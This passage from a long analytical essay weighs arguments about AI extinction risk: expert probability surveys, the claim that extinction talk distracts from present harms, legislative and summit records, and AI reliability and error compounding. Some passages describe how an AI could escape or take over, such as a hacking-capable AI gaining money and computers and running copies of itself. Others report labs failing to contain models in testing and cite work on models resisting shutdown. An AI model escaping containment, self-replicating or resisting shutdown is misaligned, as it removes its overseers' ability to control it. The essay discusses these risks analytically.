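Hinton himself has been wrong about timing. In 2023 he told reporters that "until very recently" he had thought the existential crisis was a long way off, according to Courthouse News. By November 2026 he thought there was "a significant chance" that AI would exterminate humanity, he told Channel 4 News (Kennedy, 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*). He did not think superintelligence had arrived, but he believed AI was close to being able to develop its own successors without human help.

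### Whether a takeover requires superiority at everything

If Hinton is right about AI that develops its own successors, the sceptics' other premise is also doubtful. A system that was superhuman only at AI research, and poor at politics, business and conversation, could still design a successor that was good at all of them. The first dangerous system might therefore be a narrow one, and a general superintelligence could follow soon after.

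Some routes to a loss of control may not require a general superintelligence at any stage. People of ordinary intelligence have seized countries because they controlled the army or the radio station at the right moment. An AI that was superhuman only at hacking could gain money and access to computers, then run thousands of copies of itself on them. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports a September 2026 warning by Dario Amodei of Anthropic that AI could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He may well be wrong, but his scenario doesn't require an AI that is better than people at everything.

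Extinction would take much more. Computers need electricity, spare parts and new chips, and people still run the mines, factories and power stations that supply them. An AI that killed everyone before it could replace those workers would soon stop running. It would therefore need capable robots, or have to wait for people to build them. Franzen also expects an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity to be intelligent enough to value it. That is doubtful, because skill at reaching a goal reveals little about what the goal is. He also thinks people would fight back with equally powerful AI systems on their side. This objection is better, but it depends on defenders having systems they can trust.

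A takeover would also be hard to begin if developers could always keep a system on the machines where they put it. According to Romanska, Frosst considers it unrealistic that a machine would escape its servers, but in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic reported that they had failed to contain their own models during testing. The two companies then tightened their controls and are still in charge of the models, so the failures were very far from a takeover. But they showed that containment can fail even at companies trying hard to maintain it.

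The argument from capability is therefore much weaker than it looked in 2024. AI still falls well short of people in some kinds of work, which probably makes human extinction in the next year or two very unlikely. That shortfall is less reassuring about a permanent loss of control, or about the 2030s.

### The "gut vibe check"

At the All In conference in September 2026, Gomez attacked the estimates themselves. He said a figure such as a 10% chance of extinction is a "gut vibe check on what might be coming" and "not a mathematical result", Be Giant reported. He called it "extremely misleading to the public" to offer such numbers.

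He is right that nobody calculated the figure from data. An insurer can count how many houses burned down last year, but there is no record of earlier civilisations that built superintelligence. A figure like 10% is a subjective probability, which expresses how strongly a person believes that an event will happen. One way to find it is to ask whether the person would rather bet on the event or on drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten. Someone with no preference gives the event a probability of 10%.

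Subjective probabilities have to obey some rules. The chances that something will and won't happen must add up to 100%, and new evidence should change an estimate by a definite amount. Suppose a laboratory reports a result that is three times as likely if AI is heading for catastrophe as if it isn't. A person who began at 2% should move to about 6%, and one who began at 10% should move to 25%. They agree about the evidence but still end up far apart because they started from different guesses.

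Forecasters can often test their guesses. If it rains on about 30% of the days for which a meteorologist gave a 30% chance of rain, the forecasts are good even though each one was a judgement. Estimates of the probability of extinction can't be tested this way. Someone who puts it at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 10% will both see each year that it hasn't happened yet, and if it did happen, nobody would be left to check their estimates.

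Breaking the question into parts helps less than one might hope. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that AI will become capable enough to take over, a 40% chance that it will then have harmful aims, and a 30% chance that people will then fail to stop it. Multiplying these gives 9.6%. Someone less worried who chooses 50%, 20% and 10% gets 1%. None of these six numbers is absurd, but the results differ by a factor of almost ten.

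"My guess is that they will take over," Hinton said of AI to an audience of scholars and students, according to University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*. In July 2025 he put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 20% within 20 years, as summarized in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him for work on neural networks, has no concerns. Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). On the same day Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, dismissed such talk as "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all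 humans* (Marcus, 2026).

### What surveys of experts can add

A survey can at least show whether the most outspoken people hold typical views. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked some of them for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5%, so at least half gave that figure or a higher one. The mean was about 16%, because a minority gave very high figures.

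The Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, got much lower numbers from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. About half were specialists in various risks, and the rest were "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting political and economic events. They debated for months and could earn rewards for good arguments. At the end, the median specialist in AI put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

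| Survey | Group | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Part of a sample of 2,778 AI researchers | Extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, with no deadline | 5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 | AI specialists, among 80 experts | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 | 89 superforecasters | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |

These surveys have serious weaknesses. Only about one in seven of the researchers whom Grace's team contacted replied, and people who worry about AI may have been more willing to take part. The answers also depended heavily on the wording. When the team asked about extinction or loss of power caused specifically by people's inability to control AI, the median rose to 10%, even though a disaster with one particular cause can't be more likely than a disaster with any cause. Different people answered the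 two questions, so no individual was inconsistent.

Knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone an expert on how it might go wrong. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal gives a system a reason to avoid being switched off. The experts least familiar with such ideas also tended to be the least worried.

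The superforecasters don't have a good record on AI either. In the 2022 tournament they gave an AI about a 2% chance of performing at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI specialists gave it about 9%. An AI did so in July 2025. This suggests that they underestimated how quickly AI would improve, though it doesn't show that they are wrong about extinction. All three studies also predate the results of 2026, so they are a poor guide to what researchers believe now.

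Opinion outside the field can change within days. BetaKit's *Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst wants to build more Canadian* reports that when Frosst asked the audience at an AI research conference in Toronto who thought language models threatened humanity's existence, only a few people raised their hands. He argued that many more would have done so in 2023. After the warnings of September 2026, Franzen reports, 64% of about 2,300 people in an American poll thought it at least somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. One journalist thought attitudes had changed as much in a week as they would in a year. Critics have accused the polling firm of asking leading questions about AI, but such a sudden change still supports Gomez's suspicion that many people's estimates follow the mood of the moment.

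### Why an unreliable estimate is not a low one

Gomez's complaint is fair, but it doesn't show that the danger is small. Expected deaths are the probability of extinction multiplied by the number of people who would die, so a 0.1% chance means 8 million expected deaths and a 10% chance means 800 million. These figures are useful for comparing risks, but they don't predict a death toll, since either everyone would die or nobody would.

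Suppose a minister gives each of the two figures an equal chance of being right. It would then be sensible to use their average, 5.05%, or about 400 million expected deaths. If the minister thinks the lower figure is nine times as likely to be right as the higher one, the average is still 1.09%, or about 87 million deaths. The higher figure accounts for most of the average as long as it has a reasonable chance of being right. To reach an estimate close to the lower figure, the minister would need good grounds for thinking the higher one almost certainly wrong, and calling it a guess doesn't show that it is.

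A good reply to this is that if an invented probability multiplied by 8 billion deaths can justify a law, anyone who can describe a way for the world to end can justify almost any law. Even one chance in a million comes to 8,000 expected deaths. Governments would end up following whoever described the most frightening scenario, and they could never tell whether their policies had worked, because nobody could check whether the risk had fallen from 10% to 8%. On this view, public policy should deal with dangers that officials can measure. Gomez seems to hold a similar view. At All In, he called the cyber and biological threats that concern him "real, tangible, measurable things".

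But he draws the line in an odd place. Testers can measure whether a model gives useful help with a dangerous pathogen, but not the chance that someone will use that help to start a plague. Likewise, nobody can measure the probability of a takeover, but testers can measure whether a model can break into a well-protected network, and laboratories can count how often their containment fails. A government could require stricter safeguards once a model passes such a test, without settling whether the chance of extinction is 10% or 0.1%.

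## The claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Gomez's oldest complaint about the extinction debate is that it takes government time, staff and money away from better uses. Mollman reported that by June 2023 he was describing fears of extinction as a distraction from "real risks with this technology". The distraction claim is that attention to extinction reduces attention to harms AI already causes. Many academics and human rights campaigners make the same claim, and often argue for it more fully than Gomez has.

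### What the claim assumes

The claim depends on four premises. The first is that the public and politicians have limited attention, and the second is that talk of extinction takes up a substantial share of it. The third is that this attention would otherwise go to harms AI already causes. The fourth is that an extra hour spent on those harms would do more good than an extra hour spent on extinction.

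Extinction and present harms don't necessarily compete for attention, even though attention is limited. A minister who cancels a meeting about runaway AI might spend the time on hiring software that discriminates against women, but might instead spend it persuading a company to build a data centre. Interest in one danger can also lead to interest in another. Someone who looks up AI because of a headline about extinction may end up reading about deepfakes.

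Which hour does more good depends on how likely extinction is and on what a minister could usefully do about it.

"Attention" can mean what the public worries about, what funders pay for, which laws pass or what researchers work on, and the claim may be true of only one of these. For example, a foundation can raise its budget to cover both extinction and present harms, but a parliament has a limited number of sitting days.

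### The academic case

Three Montreal academics and a Google vice president made the best case for the claim in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, a reply to the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues pointed out that governments pass only so many laws a year and that academics can't study every danger at once. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so they tend to focus on one subject. Richards and his colleagues argued that if extinction becomes a global priority, AI's biased decisions and its effects on workers and privacy will get less attention.

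They also argued that rules written with a superintelligence in mind could make other problems worse. Limiting the release of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, makes sense if the fear is an AI that spreads beyond human control. But it could also make AI less transparent and help monopolies. This objection is separate from the one about distraction, and in some ways better, because the rules would do this harm even if legislators had unlimited time.

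Richards and colleagues objected to ranking extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority, but not to research on it. They compared it to an asteroid strike, which could also wipe people out but gets little money because it is so unlikely. They expected plenty of warning, since a machine would need people until the economy ran itself, and thought governments could give the risk higher priority as automation spread. Waiting is sensible if the signs come early and governments can act on them quickly, but the paper gave more reasons to expect early signs than to expect a quick response.

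They compared the case for prioritising extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal damnation is reason enough to believe in God. If a loss is infinite, any chance of it outweighs everything else. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats extinction as infinitely bad, but not of anyone who counts expected deaths, which are finite. Much of their case also depends on their claim that extinction by a rogue AI is "extremely unlikely". A reader who thinks it fairly likely could accept everything they say about limited attention and still reach the opposite conclusion.

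The most interesting argument from Richards' group is that the two agendas are unequal, because prioritising extinction may get in the way of dealing with known harms, but not the reverse. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) supports part of this by arguing that the harms of existing AI can magnify other threats to humanity. Disinformation might weaken the response to a pandemic, for instance. But the group also accepted that some research prompted by fears of extinction, such as work on detecting manipulative behaviour in AI systems, would bring benefits now. Work on either agenda can therefore help the other, which makes the two less unequal than the group claimed.

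Other critics objected to the statement's urgency. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) asked whether the danger was as pressing as an ongoing pandemic, the war in Ukraine and climate change. The Nature editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* (2023) argued that the extinction debate lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation and leaves out other communities. If so, the people who suffer present harms could have little influence over the response even if those harms were widely covered.

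### What people worry about

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about extinction makes people worry less about present harms. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one experiment.

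Three groups of participants read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read about catastrophe, another about harms AI was already causing, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter.

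The headlines about catastrophe made people think AI was more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The figures in the next table are not consistently negative, as they would be if those people had also become less worried about present harms.

| Rating of present harms | Effect of catastrophe headlines in an earlier experiment | Effect in the third experiment |
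|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18, significant | +0.12, not significant after correction |
| Their impact if they happened (1 to 10) | −0.42, just short of significance after correction | +0.11, not significant |
| Their likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant after correction | +0.07, not significant |

The correction matters because the researchers had registered 69 predictions in advance. At the usual threshold, about three or four would look significant by chance, so the researchers required stronger evidence for each. Only the 0.42-point drop in perceived impact supports the distraction claim. Its corrected p-value was 0.051, just above the 0.05 cutoff, and the drop disappeared in the third experiment, which was larger and had each person rate every statement instead of one picked at random from each category.

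Participants in every group thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe. This is good evidence that a few frightening stories don't make people stop worrying about ordinary harms. It is much weaker evidence about what months of coverage might do, because participants read the headlines once and answered soon afterwards. Participants could also rate every danger highly, whereas a voter who gives both dangers nine out of ten still has to choose which one to write to a politician about.

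The paper's title is therefore a little too strong. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, accepts that the experiments count against the idea that individuals are distracted, but says they leave open whether funding, expertise and regulators' attention are diverted. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make well-documented harms harder to see.

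The public may not have paid attention to extinction for long enough to be distracted from present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and argued that campaigns about existential risk had not produced lasting public action. Concern rose more when the message was about jobs, relationships or mental health. The paper was published ten months before the warnings of September 2026, which reached a far larger audience.

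### Money and researchers' time

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues concluded in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) that the distraction claim is largely unsupported. They are not neutral, since one of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. But they explain their reasoning in enough detail for a reader to check it. For public interest and funding, they rely on a 2023 analysis, posted on a forum for effective altruists, that looked for signs of distraction after extinction became a popular subject that spring.

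That analysis used five indicators: new policies, Google searches, the social media followings of people who campaign on present harms, grants to their organisations, and a comparison with environmentalism. The followings seemed to grow faster during the burst of coverage about extinction. Grants did not fall. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, roughly four times as much per year as its 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years.

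The search data were more mixed. Most of the estimated effects were indistinguishable from zero. When searches about extinction rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much something varies, searches for copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations, while searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by the same amount.

These figures show cause and effect only if general interest in AI is the only thing that drives both kinds of search, which is unlikely. A lawsuit over training data, filed in a month when nobody was writing about extinction, would make it look as though talk of extinction had been suppressing interest in copyright. The author admitted that the model was wrong on this point and called the evidence weak. The grants are also hard to interpret, because foundations can take many months to decide and some of the grants were probably decided before the spring. Nobody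 knows how large the grants would have been if extinction had stayed out of the news.

There is less evidence about researchers' time, but some competition for it seems unavoidable. A person who spends the year studying whether models resist being switched off can't spend it studying bias in medical software. Swoboda and colleagues concede that there may be such trade-offs. They note that cleaning biased and abusive material out of training data might be a high priority for someone worried about present harms but useless against an AI takeover. Gomez, however, has said that scientists should study existential risks, so he accepts this one form of competition.

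### What legislators did

If talk of extinction were crowding out present harms in legislatures, the effect should appear in the laws they pass. American states are a good test because they have passed so many. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues report that he feared it would hold back the state's AI companies and thought it overlooked the dangers of smaller, specialised models. But he signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content.

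Most state AI bills in 2025 also dealt with nearer problems. *The State of State AI* (2025), by the Washington think tank Future of Privacy Forum, counted 210 bills that could affect how private companies use or develop AI. Only 2.9% were classed under frontier and foundation models, the large general systems at the centre of the extinction debate, and another 5.4% under "AI safety". High-risk automated decisions, such as those about loans or jobs, accounted for 11.7%, and health for 8.8%.

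The pattern is similar among the laws that passed. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counted 144 new state laws on AI in 2025, including those that apply only to public bodies. Of the 144, 67 dealt with deepfakes. Future of Privacy Forum's *Enacted AI Legislation* (2026) lists the main American AI laws from 2023 to 2025. Two are on frontier models, one in California and one in New York, compared with five on chatbots and four on health.

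Chatbots became the most popular subject of state AI bills in 2026. Legislators in 34 states introduced close to 100 bills about them and passed at least a dozen, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). Engine, which lobbies for start-ups, also described an Illinois bill that would require outside audits of frontier models from 2028. Legislation on present harms and legislation on frontier models were therefore advancing at the same time, with present harms far ahead.

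A count of laws is a crude measure. One fiercely contested bill on frontier models can take up more of a legislature's time than ten unopposed bills on deepfakes, and legislatures might have passed even more laws on present harms if extinction had never come up. But most of the laws are about present harms, which is evidence against the claim that talk of extinction has pushed those harms out of American lawmaking.

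A more obvious threat to those laws came from Washington. Tech Policy Press (2026) reported that Republican senators tried and failed to suspend state AI laws in 2025. That December, President Trump created a task force to challenge state laws he considered too burdensome and ordered officials to explore withholding broadband money from states that passed them. Even so, 29 states had enacted AI laws by mid-2026. The officials behind this campaign wanted fewer AI rules of almost every kind, for reasons unrelated to extinction.

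### From Bletchley Park to Delhi

International summits support the claim better than state laws do. Britain held the first summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, with about 100 participants. According to the programme in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the first day had four discussions of risk. Misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability, and loss of control each had a separate discussion, while the fourth covered elections, bias, crime, online safety and global inequality together.

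The organisers deliberately left misinformation, discrimination and mass automation to other international bodies and national governments. The UK government explained beforehand that it did not mean to minimise these problems, but that others were already dealing with them. This division of labour is reasonable if the other bodies get as much done, but they did not get the same publicity. Meanwhile, as a philosopher observed in *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to Nature, the question of extinction had reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament.

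A House of Lords committee shared Gomez's concern. It called fears for human existence exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from nearer problems, although it accepted that catastrophe could not be ruled out. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* cites the committee's view but adds that the usual list of near-term dangers also neglects poorer countries.

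Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026), who are critics of the AI industry, recall in *The India AI Impact Summit 2026* that the focus on extreme risks at Bletchley also provoked a heated debate about the need to return to existing harms. Their main complaint is that the declaration signed there and the safety promises companies made in Seoul in 2024 deal with a narrow range of future risks and offer much less on work, competition or children's safety.

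The Paris summit of February 2025 gave some idea of what happens when extinction is dropped from the agenda. The French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* listed five themes: public service AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. The final statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada published, does not mention extinction or loss of control. Banners in the main hall promoted "AI Science, not Science Fiction", according to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*. The Washington Examiner's *JD Vance praises AI as ‘most promising’ technology seen ‘in generations’* reported that Vance, the American vice president, told the audience he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety.

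The AI Action Summit in France made some progress on present harms. Governments discussed AI's energy use at a summit for the first time and agreed to set up a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. But the summit did more for investment. France announced commitments of more than €109 billion, and CSIS found in *France's AI Action Summit* that leaders had played down both rights and risks. Two groups that campaign on present harms were disappointed. Access Now complained in *AI Action Summit* that the meeting had concentrated on rapid innovation instead of the people AI harms, and ARTICLE 19 warned in *AI Summit* of a shift towards deregulation.

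The Delhi summit of February 2026 went further in the same direction. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) called it more of a trade show than a policy conference. About 300,000 people attended, and the main subject was how to spread AI and its benefits around the world. According to JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026), Amnesty International said the summit had failed to secure concrete commitments against harmful uses of AI such as predictive policing, biometric surveillance and automated welfare decisions.

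Three summits aren't enough to show what would have happened at Bletchley without the talk of extinction. The hosts had different aims, and by the time of the Paris summit the United States had a new government that disliked AI regulation. Still, most of the attention taken from extinction in Paris and Delhi went to promoting AI, which is some evidence against the assumption that it would go to present harms.

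### Gomez's version of the claim

Gomez's complaint is about politicians' attention, so laws and summits are better tests of it than newspaper readers' worries or grants to campaigners. The Bletchley summit fits his complaint. Three of its four discussions of risk were about the most extreme dangers, and it was the only international meeting on AI that year to draw the most powerful people in the field.

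But the first of those three sessions was about biological weapons and cyberattacks, the risks Gomez said in September 2026 that he wanted to concentrate on. Swoboda and colleagues noticed that around the time of the summit he used "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" interchangeably, and contrasted them all with immediate dangers. By his current standards, only the other two sessions, on loss of control and sudden leaps in capability, could count as distractions.

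His claim is less convincing when applied to national politics. In 2023 he wanted people to worry about fake accounts and unsupervised medical advice from chatbots. American states have since passed dozens of laws on deepfakes and several on chatbots and health, even as extinction has become a familiar subject. Those laws may be inadequate, but that could have many causes besides talk of extinction, including lobbying and the federal campaign against state regulation.

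The same people can also work on both agendas. A government team that tests whether a model can break into a company's network learns something about both ordinary crime and loss of control. The agendas are more likely to compete when a rule reduces one danger but makes another worse, as a limit on open-weight models might. Gomez would have a stronger argument if he named such rules instead of objecting to talk of extinction in general.

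The warnings of September 2026 will be the hardest test yet of his claim, because extinction has never had so much political attention. If states pass far fewer laws on chatbots, deepfakes and automated decisions in 2027 while they work on frontier models, he will have better evidence for it than he has now.

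## Reliability as the main danger

Shoham calls predictions of human extinction a stretch and thinks the trouble with AI is that it is "too dumb". He made the case in a 2025 Fortune article, *AI ‘prompt and pray’ hasn’t cut it in the enterprise*. "Prompt and pray" is his name for the usual way of using a language model, typing a request and hoping for a good answer. The model calculates the probability of each possible next word and then picks one, so the same request can produce an excellent answer or a ridiculous one. Shoham considers this inherent to language models.

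He argued that a student can put up with an occasional ridiculous answer but a company can't. Citing Amazon's cloud business, he said that only 6% of companies' generative AI projects reach everyday use. The next month he told Globes that the main reason so few do is inaccuracy, and that the errors are hard to spot because they are buried in long passages of text. He said that in business, anyone who is brilliant 95% of the time and talks nonsense the other 5% is "dead".

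Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, did not change his mind. He called them "large musing models" because they can't distinguish a sound step from a merely likely one. He conceded that they sometimes do well in fields such as mathematics, where there is a definite way to check the answer, and the proofs of autumn 2026 have shown that he was right about that.

In *Stop Prompting and Praying*, written for a 2025 Google Cloud report, Shoham called AGI a distraction and named cost and unreliability as the real obstacles for companies. His argument resembles Gomez's complaint about attention, although Shoham was discussing AGI rather than extinction.

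### Reliability, capability and alignment

Reliability is how consistently a system gives correct results on its task. Capability is what the system can do at its best, and alignment is whether it pursues the aim people intended. A pocket calculator is very reliable but not very capable. A salesperson who meets every target by misleading customers is capable and reliable but pursues the wrong aim.

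In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton (2026) borrowed a more detailed definition of reliability from aviation and nuclear engineering. They ask whether an agent gets the same result each time, copes with small changes in its instructions or tools, and can tell when it is likely to be wrong. They also ask how much harm it does when it fails. Consistency alone is not enough, because an agent that fails a task on every attempt is perfectly consistent. They warn that an agent can do well on such measures while pursuing goals its user never intended.

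### How small errors add up

AI21's other remaining founder, Ori Goshen, told a conference in 2025 that language models get single tasks right about 90% of the time and that their errors compound over many steps, according to AI21 Labs' *AI all the work*. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of completing *n* steps without an error is *pⁿ*.

| Accuracy per step | Ten steps without an error | A hundred steps without an error |
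|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | Under 0.01% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.5% | 95% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A system that is right 95% of the time at each step gets through ten steps without an error only about 60% of the time. To do so 95% of the time, it needs to be right about 99.5% of the time at each step, which means cutting its errors from one in 20 to one in 200.

These figures change if the errors are related. If they all fell on the same few tasks, a system with 95% accuracy per step could complete ten steps without an error 95% of the time. If no task ever contained more than one error, it would do so only 50% of the time.

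The failures of real agents do cluster by task. METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, had agents attempt the same tasks several times. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of the results in which all of an agent's attempts at a task ended the same way in 83% of cases. If the attempts had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%. So an agent can be dependable on many tasks but consistently fail at others, where asking it to try again often won't help.

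One mistake can also lead to another. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models became less accurate when the record of their earlier work contained errors, and that making the models larger did not fix this. Letting a model reason before each answer fixed the problem, at least for the Qwen3 models in the experiment.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model for longer jobs, which assumes that an agent runs the same risk of failure for every minute the job would take a person. Under this model, an agent that completes half of all ten-hour jobs would complete 99% of jobs only if they took about nine minutes or less, and 99.9% only if they took less than a minute. The model also predicts that the jobs an agent completes 80% of the time are about a third as long as those it completes half the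 time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR found that they were shorter still, between a sixth and a quarter as long.

Researchers disagree about whether the risk of failure stays constant during a job. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that it accelerates, while Ord now thinks it falls. Zhao shows that success rates on jobs of different lengths can't resolve the disagreement, because a mixture of easy and hard jobs, each with a constant risk, can produce the same curve as a falling risk.

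Checking can help a great deal. If a checker catches nine out of ten errors and the system corrects each one before moving on, accuracy per step rises from 95% to 99.5%, and the chance of completing ten steps without an error rises from 60% to 95%. But a checker that catches only one error in four raises that chance to 68%.

The weaker checker may be more realistic when a language model does the checking. In *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, Ahmed, Sahai and Leong had 14 models judge one another's feedback on 366 faulty programs written by high-school students. The models recognised more than 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the incorrect feedback.

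### How Maestro is meant to reduce errors

AI21 launched Maestro in March 2025, a month after Shoham's article. The user gives it a request and a list of requirements, which can include a limit on cost. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI21 debuts Maestro AI planning and orchestration system* (2025), Maestro then divides the task into smaller steps and runs simulations to choose how to carry them out. It can use more computing power on a hard request, and it logs every step so staff can see how it reached the answer.

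Dividing tasks up has some independent support. *LEAD* (2026), a study of long puzzles made up of easy steps, concluded that better accuracy per step does not by itself stop errors from compounding, and that a system has to break the task into parts to stay stable.

According to AI21's guide for developers, Maestro scores its first draft between 0 and 1 on each of the user's requirements. Suppose a bank wants to answer a complaint in under 150 words, quoting the account terms and without promising a refund. If the draft scores 1 for length and for not promising a refund but only 0.4 for quoting the terms, Maestro rewrites it to fix the quotation and scores it again. It repeats this until every requirement scores 1 or the computing budget runs out, so the final reply may still fail a requirement. The user can ask for a report that shows which one.

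AI21 said that in internal tests Maestro improved the accuracy of some models by up to 50%, and that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini answered more than 95% of requests correctly with its help. Globes' *AI21 launches Maestro planning and orchestration system* adds that the 50% applied to models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on complex tasks. That figure is the largest improvement, not the average. By Shoham's account, 95% is also the level at which a business is dead, unless the remaining errors are mild or the system flags them.

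Researchers at IBM have reported smaller gains from a similar idea. In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) repaired answers after a model had written them. This raised the share of instructions followed by up to 7 percentage points when there were two instructions and up to 4 points when there were ten. The comparison with Maestro is rough because their method is simpler and they measured something different.

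AI21 has itself found a weakness in one of Maestro's checkers, a language model that judged solutions to programming problems. Avraham writes in *All that glitters*, a post on the company's blog, that the model strongly preferred neat, minimal solutions that resembled the official answer over less polished ones that worked. Shoham warned about this kind of error, in which a faulty answer looks like a good one.

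### "Almost zero errors"

Shoham told Globes that Jamba, AI21's language model, made "almost zero errors". He said AI21 had seen almost nothing bizarre at the organisations using the model, and gave the example of One Zero, a digital bank that wanted to automate answers to customers' questions. AI21 has published no error counts from these organisations that would let outsiders check the claim.

The closest independent measurement is the version of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* (2023) updated a month after the interview. Vectara, a company that sells AI search tools, asked each model to summarize short documents using only the facts in them. It then used its own model to check for invented claims in the summaries, counting only the 831 documents that every model had summarized.

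| Model | Summaries with invented claims |
|---|---|
| Google Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.7% |
| OpenAI GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.9% |
| AI21 Jamba 1.6 Large | 2.3% |
| Anthropic Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.4% |
| Cohere Command A | 4.5% |
| AI21 Jamba 1.6 Mini | 4.6% |

The larger Jamba model had about half the error rate of Cohere's and Anthropic's models. But its 2.3% error rate still meant that about 19 of the 831 summaries contained invented information, and someone who read ten summaries would have about a one in five chance of finding some. Summarizing a short text is also easier than advising a bank's customer on investments. Vectara later replaced the test with a longer and much harder one.

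Jamba 1.7 Large, released in July 2025, scores 6 on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, against a median of 12 for similar models (*Jamba 1.7 Large Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*). This score doesn't refute Shoham, because the index measures capability, and a weak model can still be very dependable at simple tasks such as telling people their account balance.

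### Gomez and the doctor

Gomez's favourite example of unreliability is medical advice. In 2023, Mollman reported, he wanted a doctor to oversee chatbots' medical advice because they were not yet mature enough. About a year later, on The Verge's podcast Decoder, he repeated that models shouldn't prescribe drugs on their own. But he also thought it very possible that people would one day trust a model that had read all of medicine more than they trust a doctor.

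He worried less than Shoham about AI mistakes in business, since companies already cope with salespeople who exaggerate. He expected engineers to make absurd answers so rare that nobody would ever see one, partly by having some models monitor others and partly by using fixed rules that shut a model down when it goes wrong.

The evidence from 2026 has weakened his rule less than the progress in mathematics might suggest. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on web research and simulated customer service. They ran every task five times, reworded the instructions and made the agents' tools fail on purpose. They found only small gains in overall reliability over those two years, despite large gains in accuracy. Newer models were better at judging how confident to be and broke fewer rules, but they still succeeded at a task on one attempt and failed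 on the next. They coped well with broken tools, yet many did worse when a request was reworded, which would matter in medicine because patients rarely describe the same symptom in the same words.

Artificial Analysis tests models on hard factual questions and measures how often they make up an answer when they lack the correct one. In spring 2026, the best model on this measure still did so in 17% of those cases. The most accurate model answered 57% of the questions correctly.

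Neither test measures how well a model advises patients, and both predate the strongest models of late 2026, so they can't show whether a patient would now do better with a model alone than with a doctor who uses one. Gomez always meant his rule to expire once models were good enough, but these results give little reason to think that models had reached that point by the middle of 2026. The results also suggest a problem with the rule itself. If the errors are as well hidden as Shoham believes, a doctor who has skimmed a hundred good answers may approve a bad one.

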